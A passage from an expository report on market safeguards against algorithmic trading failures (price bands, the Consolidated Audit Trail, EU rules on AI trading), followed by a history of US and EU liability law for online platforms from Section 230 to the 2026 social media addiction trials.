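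Studies of individual shares also disagree, partly because the limits differ. In Taiwan, where a share could not trade beyond its daily price limit, a 2003 study by David Cho and colleagues found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, a pattern known as the magnet effect. The evidence for the lower limit was weaker. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where hitting a limit led to an auction lasting about five minutes. The difference makes sense because a seller loses much less by waiting five minutes than by waiting until the next day.

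The American single-share pauses are much closer to the Spanish system. In a 2019 study, Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath compared paused shares on Nasdaq with similar shares that had not paused. They found that pauses tended to break one-way runs in prices and helped traders find a new price, but that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose afterwards. On this evidence, a short pause does little to calm traders. It is most useful when a lack of buyers has pushed a price away from any sensible value, and least useful when investors have real bad news to absorb.

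The exchanges think limit up-limit down has worked. In the LULD Plan's *LULD Overnight Submission Letter*, they credit it with reducing the harm from sudden price movements, and their review of 2025 found no need to recalibrate the bands. The exchanges run the system they are assessing, but a $40 share can no longer trade at one cent during the regular trading day, and that alone is a considerable improvement.

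The bands have applied only during the regular trading day, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Several exchanges plan to trade through the night, when there are fewer buyers. The SEC has approved extending the bands to overnight trading, and the exchanges expect both to begin on 6 December 2026. The bands were not a legal condition for opening at night.

### The audit trail

Investigators needed almost five months to publish a full account of a crash that lasted about half an hour. Each exchange kept records of its own market, and combining them was slow and prone to error, although regulators had long assumed they could do it when needed. In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. It would track every order in shares and options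 from start to finish.

The SEC did not approve their plan until November 2016. Exchanges were supposed to start sending data a year later, and when they asked for more time, the SEC's chairman refused. They missed the deadline, then missed new ones they had set themselves (ThinkAdvisor, *FINRA, Exchanges Set New CAT Schedule After Missing Deadline*, 2018). FINRA eventually took over from the technology company hired to build the system. In July 2024, 14 years after the crash, the operators told the SEC that the audit trail was complete.

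By then the system was far bigger than planned. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that the 2016 plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The release also lists operating budgets well above the SEC's 2016 estimate of about $55.8 million a year. The initial 2025 budget was over $248 million, and cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

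The cost led to lawsuits over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding scheme but left the database in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC approved an interim scheme in March 2026, and opponents challenged that in court too. Others objected to the government collecting so much information about ordinary investors. The SEC has since ended the collection of names, addresses and other identifying details, so investigators who need to know who placed an order must now get that information from other sources.

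On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 613 and run the audit trail itself, with money from Congress. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that brokers and exchanges would keep supplying much the same data and that the change would save more than $100 million a year. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The proposal would require most firms' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two clocks that met this requirement could still differ by a tenth of a second, long enough for Knight's program to have sent about 150 orders.

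The database would have helped investigators examine the collapse of Accenture and other shares on 6 May 2010, but it does not cover futures, and the crash began in the E-mini futures market. Anyone investigating a similar crash today would still have to combine the SEC's records with those of the futures market.

### Broad principles or detailed requirements

The CFTC, which regulates futures, took a different course. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, a long and detailed set of requirements for firms that trade futures by computer. The proposal would have required many firms with direct access to an exchange to register. It would also have required traders, their brokers and the exchanges each to run risk controls, and firms to test their programs in specified ways.

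The most disputed part would have required firms to keep their source code and show it to the CFTC on request, without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly because they regard their code as their most valuable secret. In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that would have required its commissioners to authorise each request, but the dispute continued.

In June 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal, and in December it adopted three principles in its place. Futures exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading. They must also put all electronic orders through pre-trade controls and promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. The CFTC argued that detailed requirements would soon be out of date and that exchanges and firms had already improved their controls. This argument had some basis, since CME had built Stop Logic without a federal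 rule requiring it. But principles give a regulator less to check in advance, and exchanges have commercial reasons not to be too strict with their busiest customers.

The European Union chose detailed rules in its Markets in Financial Instruments Directive II (MiFID II), which has applied since January 2018. A technical standard called RTS 6 sets requirements for firms that use trading algorithms. A firm must test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change, and must assess its own compliance every year. It must have a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Linklaters' *MiFID II* notes that RTS 6 also requires a firm to check that its systems could handle twice their busiest trading volume of the previous six months.

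European law also addressed the disappearance of market makers. A firm whose algorithms regularly act as a market maker must sign an agreement with the exchange and quote for at least half of the trading day. The duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility that sets off halts in most of a market's securities. This exception is understandable, because few firms would agree to keep buying in a crash, but it means the duty may be suspended when it would matter most.

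Even under RTS 6, firms decide how high to set the limits it requires, such as a maximum order value. Citigroup's error happened under these rules, and Knight's under a broad American standard. In both cases, someone at the firm had failed to set or connect a limit properly, so a longer list of required controls might not have helped.

### European rules and AI trading

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published a non-binding briefing for national regulators on how to apply both to AI (ESMA, 2026). The briefing grew out of a joint review of pre-trade controls that national regulators began in 2022.

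The existing definition of algorithmic trading covers any trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its price or timing, as set out in Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). This is wide enough to include trading with decision rules that a neural network learned from data, as well as rules that a programmer wrote. It also includes trading in which a person approves each order, if the algorithm has already chosen the price.

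According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's account of the briefing, ESMA expects firms to cover their use of AI in the annual self-assessment. Compliance staff, who already need a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, should also understand how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. A firm remains fully responsible for an algorithm it bought from someone else. When setting pre-trade limits, it should take into account the full range of signals its system might produce, including those from models that can give different answers to the same input.

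ESMA also wants firms to have both soft blocks, which warn the trader, and hard blocks, which reject the order automatically. Citigroup's pop-up was a soft block. A hard block on the whole basket would have rejected the order even after the trader dismissed the warning. Hard blocks are also easy to apply to AI, because a maximum order size works the same way however the program arrived at the order.

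Testing is harder to adapt. ESMA treats any change that could alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk as a reason to retest it, and expects firms to consider whether small changes add up to a large one. This works well enough for a model retrained every month. But a model that keeps learning while it trades has no obvious point at which it becomes a new version, so the firm has to decide for itself how much drift requires a new test.

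The EU's separate AI Act adds little to these rules because it does not currently class AI trading as high-risk, although its list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. The tests in RTS 6 still cover only one firm at a time. Testing a firm's systems at twice its busiest volume shows whether its computers would cope with a hectic day, but not how its algorithms would react to other firms' algorithms. If several firms used similar models, they could all pass their tests and still sell at the same moment.

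## Who answers for what users post: internet law from 1991 to 2000

Posts on the early online services often came from people nobody could identify, so anyone harmed by a post had good reason to sue the company that carried it. American courts had to decide how far that company was liable for its users' words, but their existing rules dealt with newspapers, bookshops and telephones.

### Publishers, distributors and common carriers

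Libel is written defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. American courts divided businesses that pass on other people's statements into three groups by how much control they had over those statements. A publisher, such as a newspaper, chose and edited what it printed, so it was liable for a libel in a reader's letter as if its own staff had written it. A distributor, such as a bookshop or library, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. A common carrier, such as a telephone company, carried everyone's messages without controlling them and was not liable.

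Online services did not fit any of these groups well. By 1995 Prodigy, one of the largest, had at least two million subscribers, who posted 60,000 messages a day on its bulletin boards. Its staff could not read every message before it appeared, as newspaper editors do. But Prodigy could delete a message afterward, which a telephone company cannot do with a call. The bookshop was the closest match, although a book normally has a publisher who has checked it and whom an injured person can sue. A bulletin board message might have no such publisher, only an author using a made-up name.

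### Two rulings that made moderation risky

CompuServe, a rival of Prodigy, offered its subscribers more than 150 discussion forums. An outside company, Cameron Communications, ran the Journalism Forum and arranged for it to carry *Rumorville USA*, a daily newsletter about broadcasting. In April 1990, *Rumorville* allegedly called a competing newsletter, *Skuttlebut*, a "new start-up scam". *Skuttlebut*'s developers sued CompuServe and *Rumorville*'s publisher. The case, *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), went to the federal court for the Southern District of New York.

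Judge Peter Leisure ruled for CompuServe without a trial. He compared the service to a library, which can refuse to stock a publication but has little control over the contents of those it does stock. *Rumorville*'s publisher loaded each issue onto CompuServe's computers, where approved subscribers could read it immediately, so CompuServe had no chance to review it first. CompuServe could therefore be liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the remarks, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that it did. In *The CompuServe Case* (1992), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the ruling as a model for services on which users post freely, but said that this did not include Prodigy.

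Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and compared its standards to those of a responsible newspaper. In October 1994 an unidentified user wrote on its *Money Talk* board that Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, and its president, Daniel Porush, had committed "major criminal fraud" in a share offering. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. On 24 May 1995 Justice Stuart Ain of a New York trial court held that Prodigy was a publisher, because it had content guidelines, software that screened messages for offensive language, and "board leaders" who could delete messages (ruling reprinted in the electronic newsletter *Computer underground Digest*, 1995). Prodigy had argued that it long ago stopped reading every message before it appeared, but Ain thought that partial control still counted as editorial control.

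The *MediaLawLetter* (1995) reported that the ruling did not decide whether the accusations were false or whether Prodigy had taken enough care. Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit before trial that October, after Prodigy said it was sorry if the messages had caused any injury, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Ain refused to withdraw his ruling.

Together, the two decisions penalised moderation. Suppose two services each receive 60,000 messages a day. One leaves everything up and is liable only for libels it knows or should know about. The other deletes 600 abusive messages, and a court then treats it as the publisher of the remaining 59,400, including those no employee has seen. The easiest way for the second service to reduce its legal risk would be to stop deleting messages. Ain had considered this objection, but he expected customers who wanted a family service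 to pay enough to cover the added risk. That might have worked for a large subscription service, but it did not help someone running a free bulletin board. Ain's ruling did not bind other courts, but any service with readers in New York had to take it seriously.

CompuServe and Prodigy were more alike than the rulings suggest. Cameron's contract allowed it to edit and delete material in the Journalism Forum according to standards set by CompuServe. Prodigy's board leaders were also contractors, and under their agreement they were not its agents, but Ain decided that they were because Prodigy directed them so closely. A service's liability depended heavily on how it organised and advertised its moderation, and those choices had little to do with how much harm a particular message did.

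### How Section 230 works

Congress overturned the Prodigy ruling in eight and a half months, compared with the 22 years it took to pass a safety law after the first major steamboat explosion. It moved faster this time mainly because a suitable bill was already going through Congress. Senator James Exon of Nebraska wanted to make it a crime to send indecent material online where children could see it. On 14 June 1995 the Senate voted 84 to 16 to add his Communications Decency Act to a large telecommunications bill.

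Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an alternative. They wanted parents and online services to do the filtering, but services could hardly do much of it while the Prodigy ruling stood. Cox recalls in his retrospective, *Section 230*, that nobody in the House spoke against the proposal, which passed by 420 votes to 4 on 4 August. House and Senate negotiators then kept both measures because senators did not want to reverse a public vote against pornography. President Clinton signed the combined bill on 8 February 1996. The Supreme Court struck down Exon's ban on indecent material the following year but left Section 230 in place.

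Section 230 is titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. Its most important provision, subsection (c)(1), bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". If the law had applied to Prodigy in 1994, (c)(1) would have stopped Stratton Oakmont's claim over the messages that stayed up. If a board leader had deleted them and their author had sued, Prodigy could have relied on (c)(2).

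The person who wrote the material remains liable. A service loses its protection for anything it helped to create or develop, even in part. This limit became much more contentious once services began recommending and generating material. The section does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, including copyright. In 2018 Congress added an exception for some sex-trafficking claims.

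A service does not have to block or screen anything to qualify for protection under (c)(1), despite the section's title. Congress removed the penalty for moderating without creating one for failing to moderate. It also did not explicitly address a service that knows a message is libellous and leaves it up.

### Zeran v. America Online

On 25 April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted a message on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board advertising T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The message told buyers to call "Ken" at a Seattle number. It was a hoax, and the number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who ran a business from home and could not change his number without losing customers. He received angry calls, including death threats. This account comes from Wilkinson's opinion in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), which takes Zeran's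 allegations as true because the case never reached trial.

Zeran rang AOL the same day. An employee promised to remove the message but said that AOL did not publish retractions. Another advertisement appeared the next day, and more followed over the next four days. Zeran kept ringing, and AOL told him that it would soon close the poster's account. By 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. On 1 May an announcer at an Oklahoma City radio station read out the first message and urged listeners to ring the number, which brought many death threats. The calls fell to about 15 a day only after a newspaper exposed the hoax and the station apologised.

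Zeran sued AOL in April 1996. He did not sue the person who had posted the messages because, he said, AOL's poor records made it impossible to identify the poster. The messages were posted before Section 230 became law, but the courts applied it because he filed the suit afterward.

Zeran's lawyers argued that Congress had protected online services only from liability as publishers. A bookshop that knows a book contains a libel and keeps selling it is liable as a distributor, and Section 230 does not mention distributors. AOL knew about the messages because Zeran had repeatedly told the company about them.

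The Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected this argument in November 1997. Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson pointed out that in defamation law, anyone who passes on a libel "publishes" it. On this view, a distributor is a kind of publisher to which courts apply a more lenient test, so a ban on treating AOL as a publisher also covers distributor liability. Being told about a message did not change AOL's position, because it then had to decide whether to keep or remove the message, which is a publisher's decision.

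Wilkinson also considered what would happen if a service could be liable for a message once someone complained about it. The service would have to investigate every complaint quickly and judge whether the message was defamatory. Because it could be liable for leaving a message up but not for taking one down, it would tend to remove whatever people complained about. Anyone who disliked a message could exploit this at no cost by calling it libellous. A service that searched its own boards for offensive material would also find more libels and so face more lawsuits, which would discourage searching, just as the Prodigy ruling had.

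The argument from the wording is the weaker of the two. Leisure and Ain had both contrasted "publisher" with "distributor," and Congress, which was responding to Ain, could have undone his ruling by ending publisher liability alone. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned Wilkinson's reading of "publisher" in 2020, in a statement on a case the Supreme Court declined to hear. Congress did praise online political debate and minimal regulation in the section's opening findings, so the FindLaw essay *Zeran v. AOL* goes too far when it accuses Wilkinson of inventing a broad free-speech purpose for a law meant to encourage screening.

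Wilkinson's practical argument is better, but it shows only the danger of making services liable for every complaint they fail to act on. It does not explain why a service should be free to ignore a complaint when its own staff agree that it is justified, as AOL's employee apparently did on the first day. Congress or the courts could have limited liability to obvious cases. Lawyers would then have argued over which cases were obvious, but they already do so in other areas of law.

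Other courts followed Wilkinson. A California appeals court tried to keep distributor liability, but the California Supreme Court reversed it in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) and also protected individual users who repost someone else's words. Ballon (2017), in *Zeran v. AOL and Its Inconsistent Legacy*, noted that no court had rejected *Zeran* in a precedential opinion.

### Copyright notices and the European safe harbours

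In 1998 Congress gave copyright owners much of the power Wilkinson had just denied to victims of libel, which was to make a service liable by notifying it of unlawful material. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) creates several safe harbours, or conditional protections from liability. The one for hosts, meaning services that store users' material, applies only if the host does not know about an infringement or quickly removes or blocks the material once it learns of one. The host must also name an agent to receive complaints and have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

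A complaint must identify the copyrighted work and the copy, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The complainant must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner. The host removes the copy and tells the user, who can send a counter-notice if the removal was a mistake. The host then restores the copy after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant has gone to court, so the host doesn't have to decide who is right. Someone who knowingly sends a false notice may have to pay damages.

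The European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 applied the same test to most kinds of unlawful material, including libel and copyright infringement. It set out different conditions for three activities:

- **Conduit.** A company that merely transmits data is protected if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter its contents. Knowing that the contents are unlawful does not remove the protection.
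- **Caching.** A company that makes temporary copies to speed up delivery must remove them once it learns that the original has gone or that a court has ordered its removal.
- **Hosting.** A company that stores material for users is protected until it knows that something is unlawful, or, in a claim for damages, until it is aware of facts that make this apparent. It must then act quickly to remove the material or block access to it.

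This improved on the old print categories by classifying activities instead of businesses. The same company could be a conduit for its customers' email and a host for their web pages. The Directive also barred governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, although courts could still order a service to end a particular infringement. It did not prescribe a form for complaints or require a counter-notice, and left such procedures to member states. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, kept the three safe harbours and added detailed rules on complaints and appeals.

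Suppose a customer falsely writes on a review site that a builder stole deposits from three families. To illustrate the post, the customer copies a picture of the builder's van from a photographer's website. The builder and the photographer both complain to the site.

| Law | Who relies on it | If the site does nothing | If the site removes the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US) | Builder, about the accusation | The builder cannot recover damages from the site | The customer will rarely have a claim against the site |
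| Section 512 (US) | Photographer, about the picture | The site loses its safe harbour for the picture | The customer can send a counter-notice |
| E-Commerce Directive (EU) | Both | The site loses its safe harbour if the complaint made the illegality apparent | National law and the site's terms decide whether the customer can object |

In the United States, the photographer's picture may well disappear within days while the customer's accusation stays up, even though the accusation could ruin the builder and the photographer has perhaps lost a small licence fee. The builder can sue the customer if he can find out who that is. In the EU he can also put pressure on the site, but the site has to work out whether the accusation is false. If a site loses its safe harbour, the builder or photographer must still win an ordinary lawsuit to hold it liable, but few sites will risk that for one customer's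 review.

The European rules would work less well if the accusation were true, because a dishonest builder can send the same complaint as an honest one, and the site may be unable to tell them apart.

### How often takedown notices are wrong

Congress designed the copyright procedure for complaints that people would write and read one at a time. Google received only 734 notices in the first few years after March 2002, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, summarising a 2006 study by Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter. Copyright owners later began using programs that search for copies and send notices automatically. A single notice can list many web addresses, each counted as a separate request, and by 2013 there were tens of millions of requests a month.

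Urban, Karaganis and Schofield carried out the most detailed study of these requests, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They drew a random sample of 1,826 from more than 108 million requests made over six months in 2013, using Lumen, a public archive to which Google and other companies send copies of the notices they receive. A team with legal training checked each request by hand and found that nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In about one request in 25, the material targeted did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which would mean roughly 4.5 million such requests across the full set. Others failed to identify the work or the copy clearly, or ignored a possible defence of fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

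All the requests in that sample appeared to be automated. The researchers also sampled requests about Google's image search, which mostly came from individuals and small businesses. They had serious doubts about 70% of these, but one person had sent 53% of the sample, and all of that person's requests were probably invalid. Without them, about 36% of the requests were doubtful (17 of the remaining 47 percentage points), so people working by hand did no better than the programs.

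Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the study covered mainly notices sent to Google, which had helped pay for the research. The researchers disclosed the funding and said Google had no influence on the work. The narrow coverage is the more serious problem, since 99.8% of the 108 million requests concerned Google's web search, according to TorrentFreak. A post on a University of Akron blog adds that the researchers did not properly explain how they had divided up the notices before sampling. The results describe requests to one very large search engine, while most of the services the researchers interviewed still received few notices and had staff review them.

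Questionable requests also don't show how much material was wrongly removed, because Google may have refused some and others pointed to websites that had already closed. The best evidence on removals comes from small tests described in the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021). In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a well-known nineteenth-century essay, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then sent each a false copyright complaint. Seven took it down. Researchers at Oxford ran a similar test with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider removed it without question, while an American one first asked for the formal statements that the DMCA requires. One provider on each side is too few to compare the two laws, but the result does suggest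 that a little paperwork deters false complaints.

Users seldom challenge wrongful removals. The services that Urban and colleagues interviewed described the counter-notice as impractical and little used. In a 2019 survey by Jon Penney, only 34% of 1,296 people said they would challenge a removal they thought was wrong. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a remedy in which a user pays a deposit to have an independent body review the removal, and the service refunds the deposit if the user wins. In the experiment, this led more users to complain and services to make more correct decisions.

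Wilkinson was therefore right that services would remove lawful material to protect themselves. The Stanford review points out that many of the studies showing this came from people with an interest in free expression, and that there is little research on the opposite error, where services leave unlawful material up after a valid complaint.

### Whether the immunity was worth its cost

Supporters of Section 230 credit it with making the modern internet possible. Cox argues that without it Yelp could face a lawsuit over any bad restaurant review, and that almost every site that shows what its users write would face the same risk. Review sites depend on criticism, and the businesses criticised have the money and motive to sue. Section 230 also allows courts to dismiss many cases early, which matters a great deal to small sites that could not afford a trial even if they would win it.

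The internet could evidently develop without complete immunity, so long as services had some protection for material they did not know about. Europeans have had review sites, forums and social networks while European hosts could be liable for ignoring a valid complaint. American video and music sites grew under the DMCA, although copyright was among their greatest legal risks. Immunity may explain why so many of the largest services are American, but so may American venture capital and a huge home market, and nobody has managed to separate their effects.

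The harm to victims is easier to see in individual cases than to add up. Zeran received nothing from AOL, and his separate suit against the radio station also failed. A European-style rule would have given him only limited protection, because even if AOL had removed each advertisement promptly, the hoaxer could have posted another, as happened on the second day. The worst of the calls came after the radio broadcast, and the announcer used a copy of the first message. To protect Zeran properly, AOL would have had to watch for new messages containing his telephone number. Searching for one number is not a great burden, and a court could have required it without making AOL liable for everything on its boards.

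Stratton Oakmont's case is the best argument against holding a service liable for ignoring complaints about users' posts. Porush and the firm's founder, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so the anonymous accusations against the firm may well have been true. If Prodigy had faced that liability, it would probably have deleted the accusations, and investors would have lost a warning about a firm that was cheating its customers.

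## Liability for recommended and generated content, 2008 to 2026

A bulletin board in 1995 showed every subscriber the same messages. By the 2010s Facebook and YouTube were choosing what each user saw, and since late 2022 chatbots have written answers that no user posted. Congress has barely changed Section 230 in that time. A service still loses its protection for anything it helped create or develop, so American courts have had to decide how much a service can do with users' material before it becomes partly the service's own.

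### Menus, blank boxes and a speed filter

Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. Before users could search, the site made them choose answers from menus about their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children. It then used the answers to decide which listings to show them. Two California fair housing groups sued, arguing that a landlord could not lawfully ask such questions.

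In 2008 an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that a website helps to develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The menus met this test because the site wrote the questions and made users answer them. The site also had a blank box in which users could describe what they wanted. It kept its protection for whatever they typed there, however discriminatory, because the box did not push them towards an illegal answer.

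Chief Judge Alex Kozinski, who wrote the opinion, wanted courts to decide close cases in the website's favour to spare it "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, has said that Kozinski read the law correctly. Roommates.com still won in 2012, when the same court decided that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate and that the questions had therefore been legal.

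*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) gave plaintiffs a different way to avoid Section 230. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had used a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed over the picture. Many users wrongly believed that the app would reward them for reaching 100. The parents of two of the men sued Snap for designing a dangerous product.

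The Ninth Circuit let the case go ahead. The parents thought Snap should have removed or changed the filter, and the court reasoned that Snap could have done so without reading or deleting any messages. Snap had also made the filter itself, and the filter encouraged speeding whether or not anyone posted the picture.

Lawyers soon began describing many kinds of complaints as design defects, but judges have not always accepted the label. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by a boy whom the dating app Grindr had matched with adult men who abused him. The court reasoned that a duty to prevent such matches would have required Grindr to monitor what its users posted, and that Section 230 rules out such a duty.

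### Where the courts disagree about recommendations

A recommendation system can greatly affect how many people see a post without changing its text. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), American victims of Hamas attacks and relatives of victims argued that Facebook's algorithms had delivered Hamas's material to the people most likely to sympathise with it. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled for Facebook. The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided where to put material and whom to aim it at, and that Facebook did not stop being a publisher by using software that did this well. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part. He argued that when Facebook suggests a friend or a group, it sends its own message and creates a connection between people, and that neither of these is publishing someone else's words.

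In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court had a chance to decide whether Section 230 protects recommendations. The family of a student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris in 2015 had sued, saying that YouTube recommended the group's videos. A companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, arose from a nightclub attack in Istanbul, and the only issue was whether social media companies had aided terrorism by letting the group use their services. The Court unanimously decided that they had not. A company aids a wrong only if it consciously and culpably takes part in it, and these companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else, with algorithms that treated its videos like any others. The claims in *Gonzalez* had much the same weakness, so the Court sent that case back without interpreting Section 230.

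In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate content. The Court said that platforms make "expressive choices" when they use their own standards to select and order posts, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. Lower courts applied this reasoning to Section 230, although the case was about free speech.

The Third Circuit relied on this in *Anderson v. TikTok* that August. TikTok had shown a ten-year-old girl recommended videos of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged viewers to choke themselves, and she died after trying it. The court reasoned that if a feed is TikTok's own expression under the First Amendment, it is also TikTok's own information under Section 230, which protects only information that someone else provides. The court suggested that it might have ruled differently if the girl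 had found the videos by searching for them.

The Ninth Circuit refused to follow *Anderson* in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (April 2026). Two women from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, sought at least $150 billion for Rohingya who had lost their homes in the violence there. They said an algorithm Facebook introduced in 2009 promoted posts that drew strong reactions, and that the attention encouraged people to write more of them. Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion illustrates the claim with two posts by one user, a recipe for fish curry and an invented Rohingya conspiracy. The conspiracy post gets more comments, so Facebook shows it to more people, and the user learns to stop posting recipes.

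The court accepted for the sake of argument that this had happened and still ruled for Meta, Facebook's owner. The court's earlier decisions treated matching users with content as publishing. Under the Roommates.com test, the algorithm had not contributed to what made the posts unlawful, because it promoted whatever got a reaction and did not single out posts about the Rohingya. But all three judges said they thought the court's precedents had extended Section 230 too far. Judge Marsha Berzon, whose concurrence Judge William Fletcher joined, would have adopted the reasoning in *Anderson*.

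| Opinion | Is recommending a form of publishing? | Whose information is the recommendation? | Does Section 230 protect the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Force* majority (2019) | Yes | The user's | Yes |
| *Anderson* (2024) | Not the deciding question | The service's | No |
| *Doe 1* (2026) | Yes | The user's | Yes |
| Berzon in *Doe 1* (2026) | No | The service's | No, if precedent allowed |

The judges agree that the statute protects a service that merely leaves a post up. They disagree about two terms in one of its sentences, "publisher" and "provided by another", and a plaintiff needs to win on only one of these terms.

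In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that every decision to publish gives some material priority over the rest, and that book publishers also promote their books. He argues that if Section 230 doesn't cover recommendations, it will protect little more than file storage. He is right about what publishers do but slightly overstates the consequence. Section 230 would presumably still protect a service that showed posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, though few large services now work that way.

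A more awkward problem with *Anderson* is that it can penalise services for moderating, which Congress passed Section 230 to prevent after the ruling against Prodigy. *Moody* was about platforms that order posts by their own standards, and it left open whether an algorithm that only maximises engagement expresses anything. Suppose one service demotes cruel posts because its guidelines discourage them, and another shows people whatever they are most likely to click on. The first has clearly made an expressive choice, so *Anderson* exposes it to lawsuits. The second can argue that it has expressed nothing and is still protected. Berzon's approach avoids the problem by treating every recommendation as the service's own message, however the service chose it.

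The plaintiffs asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear *Doe 1*, and Meta opposed the request (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). *Doe 1* is a poor case for changing the law. The trial judge had dismissed it because the plaintiffs sued too late, and Goldman points out that the appeals court never said this was wrong. Nelson himself thought that the 2009 algorithm, which was not tailored to individuals, made a weaker test case than a modern one would.

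### The social media trials of 2026

While appeals courts argued about recommendations, lawyers for children, parents, schools and states built cases on the reasoning in *Lemmon*. They claimed that social media apps had harmed children by keeping them hooked, whatever the content. On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had used their services since childhood. A jury in New Mexico had found against Meta the day before, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

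The Los Angeles jury awarded the woman $6 million. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's posts and not to the platforms (Varona, 2026, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta and YouTube have both appealed.

Massachusetts' highest court had rejected a similar argument from Meta in the state's suit over Instagram. It found that the alleged harm came from the platform's design and not from the information on it, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). Less than three weeks later, *Doe 1* reached the opposite result on a claim also framed as bad design.

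The two rulings are easier to reconcile if one considers whether the injuries depended on what the posts said. The Rohingya plaintiffs' injuries did, and Massachusetts claims that the injuries of Instagram's users do not. A teenager might still scroll late into the night through a feed of nothing but recipes, but recipes would not lead anyone to burn down a village. Meta can fairly reply that nobody gets hooked on an empty feed. Juries, and perhaps expert witnesses, will find it hard to separate the appeal of the app from the appeal of the videos.

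In August, Meta and TikTok lost a dispute over when they could appeal, and that loss may matter more than either verdict. They had asked the Ninth Circuit to review a trial judge's Section 230 rulings before any trial. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), the court held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued, so a company must normally wait for a final judgment before it appeals. The decision allowed more than 3,000 federal lawsuits to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026).

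The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warns that the cost of fighting weak claims will push services to take down lawful posts. That is a real danger for small companies. Under the ruling, they can still ask the trial judge for an early dismissal, but they lose the quick appeal if the judge rules wrongly.

A federal trial of four states' claims against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August and ended in a settlement eight days later. The judge approved the deal the same day. According to *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026), Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other platforms adopt similar protections. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026), so even the full $17.1 billion would average less than 1% of that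 revenue per year over the ten years.

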